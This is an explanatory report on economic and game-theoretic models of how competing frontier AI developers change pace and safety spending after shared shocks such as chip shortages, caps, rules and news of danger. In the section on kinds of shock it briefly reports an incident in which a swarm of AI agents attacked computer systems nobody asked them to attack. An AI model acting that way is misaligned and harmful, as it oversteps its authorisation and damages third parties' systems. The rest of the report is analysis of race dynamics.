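# How competing AI developers respond to shocks that hit them all

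## What a shared shock is and what a developer compares when one arrives

A shared shock is a single event that changes the costs, resources, rules or known risks of every competitor in a market. In artificial intelligence, the competitors are the few companies trying to build the most capable general-purpose models, and shared shocks include chip shortages, new laws and accidents that reveal a danger. Each company must decide whether to speed up, hold steady or slow down, usually without knowing how badly the shock has hurt the others.

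### The developers, their compute and the prize

Five American developers have the most compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. The figures below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI converts each company's hardware into equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip.

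| Developer | Compute at end of 2025 (median, H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Main source of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company's fleet |
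| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company's fleet |

Chinese developers follow at least several months behind, by the estimates that Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites, and they have much less compute.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes three ways a developer uses its compute: serving customers, doing capability research to train stronger models, and doing safety research to make models less likely to cause harm. Gan stresses that all three draw on the same chips, so a chip that serves a customer cannot also run an experiment.

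Anthropic argues that most past gains in AI performance came from using more compute, and that a lead in compute compounds because better algorithms also come from experiments that use a lot of compute. It made this argument while lobbying for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so it had a reason to stress chips. Newer evidence from inside Anthropic complicates the argument a little. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause; most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. But AI that helps with research also runs on chips, so a developer that loses compute may lose some of its ability to build its next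 model. That is a reason to take even a temporary shortage seriously.

Accounts of AI competition differ on what a developer gains by being first. Gan assumes a commercial prize, which a developer has better odds of winning if it reaches a very advanced model sooner. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), has no finish line. In their model, a firm earns profit at every moment, more when its own model is stronger and less when its rival's is. Anthropic's essay on the United States and China also rejects the idea of a finish line. The choice of assumption matters a good deal when a shock delays a firm. A two-month delay could lose the firm the whole prize if a finish line is close, but if profit is continuous, it would mean two months of weaker sales, plus whatever compounds from them.

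Leading developers may gain influence as well as money. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### Kinds of shock

The simplest shared shock makes an input more expensive. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, in Hindustan Times, cites a figure from the consultancy SemiAnalysis that the hourly price of H100s on a one-year contract rose 60 percent in a year during the compute shortage of 2026. A developer can still buy as much as it wants if it pays the higher price.

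That changes when there is a fixed quantity to divide, because any chip one developer gets is unavailable to the others. The leading developers have not quite reached that point. OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top five developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The leading developers could therefore still grow by taking a larger share of the total. Once they hold most of it, their growth will depend much more directly on how many chips the world makes.

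A cap is a limit on how much compute a developer may use or how fast it may advance. It constrains only developers who would otherwise exceed it, so it may stop the leader without affecting a laggard. A rule can also add compliance costs or delay releases without capping speed, for instance by requiring audits or a period of testing before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. The main attraction of a common rule, one limit or standard that binds every competitor, is that it removes much of this risk if it delays them all.

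News of danger differs from all of these because it changes each developer's estimate of the hazard without taking away anyone's chips. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it. In effect, Amodei was asking rivals to treat one company's accident as a shared shock, when they could just as well have treated it as OpenAI's problem.

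Real events often mix these kinds. An accident can lead to a rule, and the rule can raise costs.

### One cause, unequal effects

"Shared" describes the cause of a shock. How much the shock costs a particular developer is that developer's exposure, and exposures can differ enormously.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each have 100 units of compute. Both rent from the same cloud supplier, but A gets 80 of its units there and B only 10. If the supplier fails, A is left with 20 units and B with 90. The same event hit both firms, but B may well end up in a better competitive position than before.

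The example is invented, but AI developers do depend on other companies for compute. OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A breakdown at Oracle would therefore hit OpenAI first. It might affect Anthropic later if OpenAI sought spare capacity at Google and Amazon and drove up prices there.

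### Best responses, equilibrium and the contest

Whether B gains from A's misfortune depends on what each does next. In game theory, a firm's best response is the choice that leaves it best off, given what its rival is doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per firm, in which every firm is making its best response, so no firm can gain by changing only its own choice.

There can be more than one equilibrium, and firms can end up in a bad one. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing (developing at top speed) with pacing (advancing capability only as fast as safety work). When the danger is moderate, both are equilibria, and both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm that expects its rival to race no matter what does best by racing too.

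Economists also classify rivals' choices by how one firm's best response changes when the other does more. The choices are strategic complements if the best response is to do more too, and strategic substitutes if it is to do less. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer coined the terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), which analyzes how a change in one market alters competitors' strategies in another. The situation here is similar, because the shock hits the market for chips while the developers compete in the market for AI.

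*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that danger can make firms' choices complements. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profit from a stronger model, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. When the risk is low, a firm carries on whatever its rival does.

The workhorse model of rivalry is the contest, a game in which competitors spend resources for a better chance at a prize that mostly goes to one of them. In its simplest form, a firm's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everybody's effort:

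$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}$$

Here $x_i$ is firm $i$'s effort and $n$ is the number of firms. The formula works like a raffle in which each unit of effort is one ticket. Fudenberg and Koh trace it to Tullock (1980) and Skaperdas (1996). They also use it to divide a prize into shares, which suits a market that several companies split.

If firms A and B from the earlier example each put all their compute into the contest, each has a 50 percent chance of winning before the supplier fails. Afterwards, A's chance is 20/110, or 18 percent, and B's is 82 percent. B's chance rises by 32 percentage points even though B lost a tenth of its compute.

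Many models add decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. They usually do this by raising each effort to a power before dividing. With a power of 2, A's chance drops to about 5 percent. An unequal shock therefore matters more in a more decisive contest.

The same formula can make efforts complements or substitutes, depending on who is ahead. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. If the rival spends 4, a firm's best response is to spend 16. If the rival spends 25, the best response is also 25, and since this holds for both firms, it is the Nash equilibrium. If the rival spends 64, the best response falls to 16, because the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the expense. So when its rival cuts spending, a firm that is ahead also spends less, but a firm that is well behind spends more. This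 simple example leaves out the risk of disaster and any difference in costs between the firms.

### The four comparisons

When a shock arrives, a developer first has to work out its own loss, which depends on how it divides its compute as well as on how many chips are missing. In Gan's baseline, a developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. If it loses a fifth of its compute, it can take the whole loss out of customer service and do as much research as before. It could also cut safety, but that would free up at most 5 percent of its original compute. Even a cut to research may cause less delay than expected. In Gan's calibration, halving the research share stretches an 18-month path to a very advanced AI to about 22 months, mainly because the developer's stock of compute keeps growing in the meantime. Gan offers these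 numbers as an illustrative scenario, so they show only that the delay is less than proportional under those assumptions.

A developer also considers how much its rivals will lose. A company that owns its data centres will cope with a jump in rental prices more easily than one that has to sign new leases. Long contracts, spare capacity and cash also matter, but outsiders can see these only in part.

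The developers' losses determine how a shock changes the gap between them. Those losses can be equal as a percentage or as an amount, and the effect on the gap differs. Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a laggard has 50. If both lose 30 percent, the leader still has twice as much, and its chance of winning in the simple contest stays at 67 percent. If both lose 30 units, they have 70 and 20 left, and the leader's chance rises to 78 percent. A tax in proportion to compute and a flat compliance bill could therefore affect the same two companies quite differently.

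Last, the developer has to guess how its rivals will react, knowing that they are making the same guess about it. The direction of best responses matters here. A leader can relax if it expects a laggard hurt by the shock to give up, but it may decide that it can't if it expects the laggard to take a desperate gamble.

### What a developer can see of its rivals

All of this depends on observability: how much a developer can see of a rival's resources, capability or choices, and how soon.

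Resources are the easiest to see, since data centres are large and public companies file accounts, but estimates are still imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, mostly because nobody outside Google knows how much of the company's computing power its AI lab may use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports "some guesswork" in the underlying models. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have directly disclosed its capacity over time.

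A rival's capability is harder to judge. Anyone can test a released model, but a company's strongest models may be unreleased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that even public models are getting harder to measure. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and found several unreleased models behind its recent acceleration. Rivals learned little more than that, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers" (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The delay between a rival's action and the moment others can see it is called the monitoring lag, and it can last months for an unreleased model.

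It can be hard for outsiders to see how a developer divides its compute between speed and safety. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research, but they don't separate safety research from capability research. A company can also move chips between projects quickly and privately. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes bypasses the company's formal process to do so, according to people cited by Hindustan Times. Gan points out that outsiders could monitor how much compute goes to safety without making any research findings public, so such monitoring need not reveal technical secrets to rivals.

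These are easy to confuse with one another. A developer that learns its rival has lost a fifth of its chips knows something about the rival's resources, but not yet whether the rival's research will slow, because the rival may have cut service to customers instead.

### What evidence there is

Much of the evidence comes from formal models, which are good for showing which assumptions drive a result, though their numbers deserve less trust. Other evidence comes from experiments in which people play simplified races for money or points, studies of other industries that went through shortages or new rules, and the record of what AI developers said and did in 2025 and 2026. The developers' statements need particular care because a company that calls for restraint or for more chips usually stands to gain from getting it.

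Few studies test a shared shock directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This is relevant to how a lagging developer might behave after a shock widens the gap, but it does not show how two rivals respond when one event hits both mid-race and neither can see how badly the other is hurt.

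## Models of effort when costs rise or limits fall on every competitor

### Setbacks that cancel out

Some shared shocks should not change anyone's effort. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) shows this in a model of firms that reward people by rank, as when vice-presidents compete to become president. Each contestant's output is the sum of effort and luck, and the one with the higher output takes the larger of two fixed prizes.

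Suppose a bad year lowers both contestants' output by the same amount, $s$. Contestant 1, with effort $e_1$ and luck $u_1$, wins if

$$e_1+u_1-s > e_2+u_2-s$$

The $s$ appears on both sides, so it affects neither who wins nor how much an extra hour of work improves either contestant's chances. In Lazear and Rosen's solution, each contestant works until the cost of a little more effort equals the gap between the two prizes multiplied by how much that effort raises the chance of winning. The shock isn't in that equation, so effort doesn't change.

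Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, extended the result to any number of contestants and let them learn something about the shock before choosing how hard to work. Their example is a group of salespeople in one region, some of whom may know more than others about local business conditions. Knowing more makes no difference in this kind of contest, because these conditions move everyone's sales equally. A comparable shock in AI would be a rule that adds two months of testing to every developer's next release. If all that counts is who releases first, the order stays the same and nobody has a reason to change pace.

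The result holds only if the shock subtracts the same amount from every competitor's output, however hard they work. A shortage that halves the output of each hour of research reduces effort, because it also halves the lead a competitor gains from an extra hour.

In the raffle formula, by contrast, an equal percentage loss cancels out, as the previous section's example of the leader and laggard showed. It isn't obvious which formula suits AI better. A race to release a particular model looks more like the tournament, and a fight over market share looks more like the raffle.

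### When chips cost more for everyone

A price rise differs from a setback because a firm can respond by buying less. The raffle contest is simple enough to solve exactly. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. A unit of effort, say a month's use of some number of chips, costs firm 1 an amount $c_1$ and firm 2 an amount $c_2$. Firm 1's expected profit is

$$\frac{100\,x_1}{x_1+x_2}-c_1x_1$$

Firm 1 keeps adding effort until the next unit adds no more to its expected winnings than it costs, which happens where $100x_2/(x_1+x_2)^2=c_1$. The matching condition for firm 2 is $100x_1/(x_1+x_2)^2=c_2$. Dividing one by the other gives $c_1x_1=c_2x_2$, so the two firms always spend the same amount of money, even when their costs differ. Firm 1's effort, chance of winning and profit are then

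$$x_1=\frac{100\,c_2}{(c_1+c_2)^2},\qquad p_1=\frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2},\qquad \text{profit}_1=100\left(\frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}\right)^2$$

| Unit costs (firm 1, firm 2) | Efforts | Firm 1's chance of winning | Spending by each firm | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25 and 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 and 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 12.5 and 12.5 | 50% | 25 | 25 and 25 |
| 2 and 4 | 11.1 and 5.6 | 67% | 22.2 | 44.4 and 11.1 |

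If the cost of a unit of effort doubles for both firms, each buys half as many units and spends as much as before. Total effort halves, but each firm still has an even chance of winning, so neither is worse off.

If the costs rise to 2 and 4, firm 1 pays twice as much as before for each unit of effort, but its profit rises from 25 to 44.4 because firm 2 pays four times as much as before. Profit depends only on the ratio of the two firms' costs, so firm 1 would also gain if its own costs rose tenfold and firm 2's rose elevenfold.

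That last example is doubtful because it depends on the assumption that the prize stays at 100 however little effort the firms put in. In the third case, total effort is a third of what it was, and real developers doing a third as much research would presumably have worse products to sell.

At costs of 2 and 4, firm 1's profit is 44.4 percent of the prize, so the prize can fall a fair amount, to about 56, before firm 1 earns less than its original profit of 25. If the two firms' costs are equal, any fall in the prize leaves both worse off than before the shock.

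Chip prices may also rise because AI has become more valuable, in which case the prize grows too. If both rose by 60 percent, as the rental price of H100s did in the year of the compute shortage, each firm would use as many chips as before and earn 60 percent more. So whether developers slow down when chip prices jump depends on why prices jumped.

The effect also depends on whether the shock reaches every competitor. If three firms are in the contest and each pays 1 per unit of effort, each earns 11.1. If the cost then doubles for two of them, those two earn 4 each and the third earns 36. An equal cost rise that is harmless to two firms competing alone therefore hurts them when a third competitor escapes it. American developers would be in the position of those two firms under a domestic rule that doesn't bind Chinese developers.

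The model has one prize and one kind of effort, but AI developers compete in several markets. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) extends the contest with unequal costs to competitors who meet in several battles, each with its own raffle.

### Raising rivals' costs

Economists who study monopoly know the third case in the table well. *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (Williamson, 1968) examines a legal dispute over wages in the American coal industry. An industry-wide wage agreement had raised every firm's costs, but the smaller firms relied more on labor than the dominant firms, which used more machinery. The dominant firms could therefore gain from the wage rise even though they had to pay it too.

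*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) turned this into a general theory. A dominant firm with small competitors benefits from a cost increase if the increase raises the price it can charge for its existing output by more than it raises its own average cost. Suppose a new wage agreement adds \$1 a ton to a dominant coal producer's average cost and \$3 to its small competitors' cost of producing another ton. If the market price then rises by \$2 a ton, the dominant producer makes an extra \$1 on every ton without selling more.

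Raising everyone's costs can be profitable immediately, even if every rival survives, whereas a price war loses the aggressor money at first and pays off only if the rival eventually gives in. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. They also mention research races, in which a leader can increase its own spending partly to force less efficient rivals to match it. The leader is then the source of the shock.

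All this depends on how customers respond to higher prices. If they have a perfect substitute, firms can't raise the price, so higher costs reduce profits. But *Rent Increasing Costs* (Langenfeld and Morris, 1990) shows that a group of identical firms can profit from raising their own costs, even with no rival to disadvantage. In its example, 76 firms break even at a price of 62, then adopt rules that make it more expensive for each of them to expand. Output falls, the price rises to 75, and all 76 make a profit until new firms enter and compete it away. This works only if demand is steep enough, meaning that the price rises a lot when output falls a little.

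The raffle contest is algebraically the same as a market in which two firms sell $x_1$ and $x_2$ units to customers who spend 100 in total whatever the price. Because that total is fixed, doubling both firms' costs leaves their profits unchanged. Both firms would lose if customers spent less in total as prices rose, and gain if they spent more. Whether AI customers would spend more or less is an empirical question that fixing the prize leaves out.

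Audits and licences seem the AI rules most likely to have this effect. A bill of \$10 million is trivial for a developer with billions in revenue but could be serious for a small one, so a large developer can gain from a rule that costs it money. It can gain whether it supports the rule sincerely or to hurt its rivals, so the gain doesn't reveal its motive. But because the biggest companies can gain this way, their support for a rule is weak evidence that it will cost them much.

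### Why a wider gap can slow both sides

A shock that raises only one firm's costs also affects the other firm's effort. When both firms pay 1 per unit of effort, each exerts 25 units, as before. If firm 2's cost rises to 4 per unit, it cuts its effort to 4 units. Firm 1 also cuts its effort, to 16 units, although its own cost hasn't changed.

Competitors try less when they are unevenly matched, which economists call the discouragement effect. The weaker side gives up because it will probably lose anyway, and the stronger side eases off because it can probably win with less effort. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament model, extra effort is likewise worthwhile only if it changes who wins, which is unlikely when the result isn't close. If luck follows a normal distribution and one side is ahead by one standard deviation of the difference in luck, extra effort by either side is 39 percent less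 likely to tip the result than when the two are level. At two standard deviations, it is 86 percent less likely.

Models of races that unfold over time mostly give similar results. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage patent race in *Dynamic R&D Competition*. Harris and Vickers (1985) had earlier reached a more extreme result in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*. In that model, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects its behavior only in the first stage, if at all.

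These results suggest that a shared shock's effect on the pace of AI depends partly on which firm it hits hardest. If the laggard suffers most, the gap widens and both may slow down. If the leader suffers most, the laggard has a reason to try harder. In the example with costs of 1 and 4, doubling the leader's cost to 2 lowers its effort from 16 to 11.1 and raises the laggard's from 4 to 5.6. Total effort falls slightly because effort has become more expensive, but the firms' combined spending on the race rises from 32 to 44.4.

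In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower drops out if the leader can be sure of staying ahead, even when the follower's chance of winning is almost as good. But it competes if it can jump into the lead. AI developers can do this, since a new training method can make up for a large shortage of chips. A modest gap in compute may therefore discourage a follower less than the same gap would in a race where progress comes only from steady work.

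Discouragement also requires the firms to see the gap. Fudenberg and Koh describe this branch of the literature as concerning firms that observe and respond to their rivals' progress. If firm 1 never learns that firm 2's costs have quadrupled, it stays at 25 units of effort instead of dropping to 16. If firm 2 realizes this, its best response is to exert no effort, because at a cost of 4 per unit no amount would be worthwhile against a rival exerting 25. Total effort is then 25, compared with 20 when both firms can see the change. In this simple contest, hiding the cost increase therefore raises the leader's effort and lowers the laggard's.

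### Caps that raise total spending

*Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) shows that a cap can increase effort, even though it stops firms from doing what they would otherwise have done. The paper analyzes an all-pay auction, a contest in which the highest spender always wins and the losers don't get their money back. This is the raffle contest with luck removed, so even the smallest lead is decisive.

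Suppose firm A values the prize at 100 and firm B values it at 50. B will never spend more than 50, so A could guarantee a win by spending slightly more. But then B would spend nothing, and A would have wasted most of its money. If A cut back, B would have a reason to compete again. No pair of fixed amounts is stable, so in equilibrium both firms choose how much to spend at random.

A spends an amount between 0 and 50, each equally likely, for an average of 25. B spends nothing half the time and otherwise chooses as A does, so its average is 12.5. Together they spend 37.5 on average. A wins three times out of four and makes an average profit of 50, while B breaks even on average.

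With a cap of 24, A can no longer deter B by threatening to outspend it. If both spend 24, each has an even chance of winning. The prize is worth 50 to B, so that chance is worth 25, slightly more than the 24 B spends. Both firms therefore spend up to the cap, for a total of 48, and A's expected profit falls from 50 to 26.

With these values, a cap raises total spending only in the narrow range between 18.75 and 25. A cap between 25 and 50 leaves expected spending unchanged, and one below 18.75 reduces it. A cap of 10, for example, would reduce the total to 20. Che and Gale suggest that limits on research spending could likewise raise the total and bring an innovation sooner. For AI, the worry would be a compute cap just tight enough to stop the leader from pulling away, which could lead a discouraged laggard to compete again.

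The paradox depends on luck playing no part in who wins. If the same two firms, with the same values, compete under the raffle formula and effort costs 1 per unit, A spends 22.2 and B spends 11.1 without a cap. Capping A at 15 leads B to raise its spending to 12.4, but the total falls from 33.3 to 27.4. No cap can raise the total in the two-firm raffle. Whether a compute cap would raise total spending therefore depends on how decisive a small lead in AI is. If several developers can share the market despite differences in quality, the raffle is probably the better guide.

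Other papers narrow the result further. In *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006), the politician who awards the prize favors one of the lobbyists, and once a cap binds, tightening it always reduces expected spending. In *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, a lower cap may raise spending in a particular case, but it always reduces expected spending.

Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment on *Caps on Political Lobbying*, object to Che and Gale's more basic assumption that nobody can exceed the cap. In practice, competitors break caps or find other ways to spend. After Ehud Barak won the 1999 Israeli election, his party paid a \$3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance rules. American universities can't bid freely for football recruits, so the University of Oregon spent \$3 million on a locker room to attract them.

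Kaplan and Wettstein therefore treat a cap as something that makes further spending more expensive but not impossible. If the extra expense is the same for both sides, the cap changes neither the total cost nor anyone's chance of winning. Each firm in effect chooses how much cost to bear and gets whatever effort that buys, so the firm that bears more cost still wins. With values of 100 and 50, the total stays at 37.5, although more of it now goes on fines or less efficient substitutes.

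Che and Gale (2006), in their reply, accept this argument for a simple fine but point out that it requires the cap to burden both sides in the same way, which it often won't. If the stronger competitor is better at raising money and so relies on it more, while the weaker one relies more on effort, a limit on money constrains only the stronger one. The contest gets closer, which raises the total cost even though competitors can exceed the cap. A penalty such as prison can have the same effect, because an equal addition to both sides' costs is proportionally larger for the side with the lower costs.

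Developers could get around a limit on training compute by putting more into algorithms or data. If the leader is ahead mainly because it has more chips, the limit sets it back more than its rivals. But if the leader is also the best at developing algorithms, the limit might not narrow the gap at all.

### A disaster that everyone would share

Unlike a cost rise or a cap, news of danger changes what a developer expects to happen if it or a rival releases a powerful system. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that news that a disaster would be worse than expected won't slow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can do.

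In Tan's model, two competitors each decide when to deploy an AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Deployment costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and produces something worth $V$, of which the other competitor gets a share $S$. With probability $1-\pi$ it causes a disaster that costs each competitor $D$, whoever deployed it. The payoffs to the one who deploys and the one who doesn't are

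$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The disaster term is identical in both lines. When a competitor asks whether it would rather lead or follow, the term cancels, much as the bad year did in Lazear and Rosen's tournament. Leading is better whenever

$$V>\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

and $D$ isn't in that condition.

For example, suppose $I$ is 10, $\pi$ is 0.8 and $S$ is zero, so that the winner takes everything. Each competitor then wants to deploy first once the AGI is worth more than 12.5. If a disaster would cost each of them 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the AGI is worth more than 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by it. At a value of 30, deploying yields −6 on average, but letting the rival deploy yields −20. If the disaster would cost 1,000, the region extends to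 262.5, but competitors still start to deploy at 12.5.

Tan concludes that "warning shots", accidents serious enough to alarm people but not to end the race, will have little effect unless they lead to new rules. They might even speed up the race. Suppose each competitor thinks that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability only 0.7. Each then has an added reason to go first, which is to stop a rival it considers less careful from doing so, and this reason grows stronger with the size of the disaster. If the harm from a disaster is 50, the value at which a competitor deploys falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the harm is 100, it falls to zero.

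The algebra in Tan's model is right, but the conclusion about warning shots is too strong. Developers would usually learn from an accident that disaster is more likely than they thought, as well as how bad it could be, and the probability does not cancel. If $\pi$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for both competitors, the deployment threshold rises from 12.5 to 20. So a warning shot can delay deployment in the model if developers conclude that everyone's systems are less safe than they thought.

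A bigger problem is that the comparison between leading and following leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In the earlier example, the AGI is worth 30 and the disaster cost is 100. If the rival is about to deploy, going first yields −6 and following yields −20, so going first is better. But if the rival is going to hold back, deploying yields −6 and waiting yields zero, so waiting is better. Both developers waiting is therefore also an equilibrium, and a larger disaster makes it attractive over a wider range of values. Tan recognizes this in a comparison with nuclear deterrence, where holding back preserves the status quo and the threshold for striking first does rise with the cost of war.

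Tan answers that the AGI race is already under way, so each side should assume the other will go ahead. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which examines the choice before a race begins and finds that a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. Fudenberg and Koh also find restraint in a race that has already started, because in their model stopping ends the danger and rivals can see a developer stop. These papers therefore differ on whether a developer that holds back can expect its rivals to do the same, which the cancellation argument does not settle.

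Even if the rival is certain to deploy eventually, the disaster term cancels only if waiting does not make the rival's system safer. This is an odd assumption in a model where more research time makes AGI safer. Suppose that holding back delays deployment a little, and that the rival's later system is safe with probability 0.85 instead of 0.8. The threshold then depends on the cost of a disaster. It rises from 12.5 to 18.75 if that cost is 100, and to 75 if it is 1,000.

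Smaller accidents also tend to hurt the company that causes them more than its competitors, because that company may face lawsuits and lose customers. Tan proposes to use this asymmetry by making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit. In the example, an extra penalty of 50 for the deployer if the system fails would double the threshold to 25. Courts and customers already impose some such penalty, so the assumption behind Tan's result, that a failure hurts all competitors equally, is most plausible for disasters that would also destroy courts and customers.

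The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the runner-up kept 40 percent of the prize, the threshold would be 62.5, and with a disaster cost of 100 the suicide region would disappear. The market for AI models is currently closer to this split than to winner-takes-all, though Tan would reply that AGI will be different.

Tan notes that AI development accelerated in 2024 and 2025, during loud warnings, which is consistent with the model. But it would also have accelerated if the expected prize had grown faster than the perceived danger.

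Tan's treatment of observability is more persuasive and depends less on the cancellation. A leader that can verify that its rival is far from being able to deploy can wait until deployment is worth the risk. Close to the finish, however, transparency becomes dangerous, because a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. In Harris and Vickers's race, a laggard slows down when it sees the leader pulling away, but Tan's laggard can still win by deploying first, even if its system isn't ready.

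## Models of the split between speed and safety when compute or rules change for all

In the contests described so far, each developer puts in only one kind of effort. If chips cost twice as much, each firm buys half as many and keeps the same chance of winning. But developers also divide their compute between speed and safety, and a shortage may change that split. Scarcity could make a race safer by slowing it down, or more dangerous by reducing safety research. Economists' models that include both uses of compute give different results about which effect is larger.

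### When dearer chips reduce the danger

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy compute at a price $r$ and divide it between performance and safety. If firm $i$ uses $X_{p,i}$ for performance and $X_{s,i}$ for safety, it gets

$$p_i=B\,X_{p,i}^{\beta},\qquad s_i=A\,X_{s,i}^{\alpha}\,p_i^{-\theta}$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's performance and $s_i$ is the odds that the firm doesn't cause a disaster, so an $s_i$ of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive each kind of research is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly results grow with compute. The important number, $\theta$, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

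A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the raffle. The prize is worth 1. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs every firm $d$, whoever causes it. Firm $i$'s expected payoff is therefore

$$u_i=\sigma\,\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}-(1-\sigma)\,d-r\,(X_{s,i}+X_{p,i})$$

where $\sigma$ is the chance that no firm causes a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues find that when the firms are identical, a rise in the price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if $\theta>\alpha/\beta$.

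Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, so that doubling performance takes four times as much compute. To keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster, a firm that doubles its performance needs eight times as much safety compute if $\theta$ is 1.5, but only twice as much if $\theta$ is 0.5. With $\theta$ at 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster therefore fall when a firm scales up both uses of compute by the same factor, and rise when it scales both down.

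Multiplying both uses of compute by $c$ multiplies the odds of safety by $c^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. So halving both raises the odds by 19% if $\theta$ is 1.5 and lowers them by 16% if $\theta$ is 0.5.

A price rise isn't quite the same as an equal cut, because firms can also change the split between speed and safety. The table below shows the model's results for two firms that each start with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, when the loss from a disaster is half the value of the prize.

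| | Chance of no disaster at the start | If both uses of compute halve | If the price doubles and firms choose a new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta=1.5$ | 81.0% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| $\theta=0.5$ | 81.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |

The firms partly undo the effect of the shock. When scarcity improves the odds of safety, a little extra safety is worth less to them, so they move some compute toward performance. When scarcity worsens the odds, they move some toward safety. Rationing that halved each firm's compute would have almost the same effect as the price rise, because either way the firms would have about half as many chips to divide.

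In this example, doubling the price of chips changes the chance of avoiding a disaster by only one or two percentage points. Other starting values would give different numbers, but this mechanism alone is not enough to show that a shortage will make AI much safer or much more dangerous.

### When the price changes for only one firm

Few real shocks change everyone's costs equally. Jensen and colleagues also model what happens when compute gets cheaper for only one firm. Unless $\theta$ is low, a modest discount makes a disaster more likely, for much the same reason as when both prices fall. But as the discounted price approaches zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent for every value of $\theta$ they show. The firm with the discount gets so far ahead that its rival can hardly compete, so the leader can spend its cheap compute on safety.

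The same curve applies when the price of compute rises for only one firm. The rise makes a disaster less likely unless $\theta$ is low or the firm had been getting its compute for almost nothing. Losing that nearly free supply would put the firm back into a close race.

The end of the curve where compute is almost free depends on the assumption that the prize is the same size however good the winner's model is. A developer that earns more from a stronger model would keep improving it even without a rival, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result would not strictly hold in that case.

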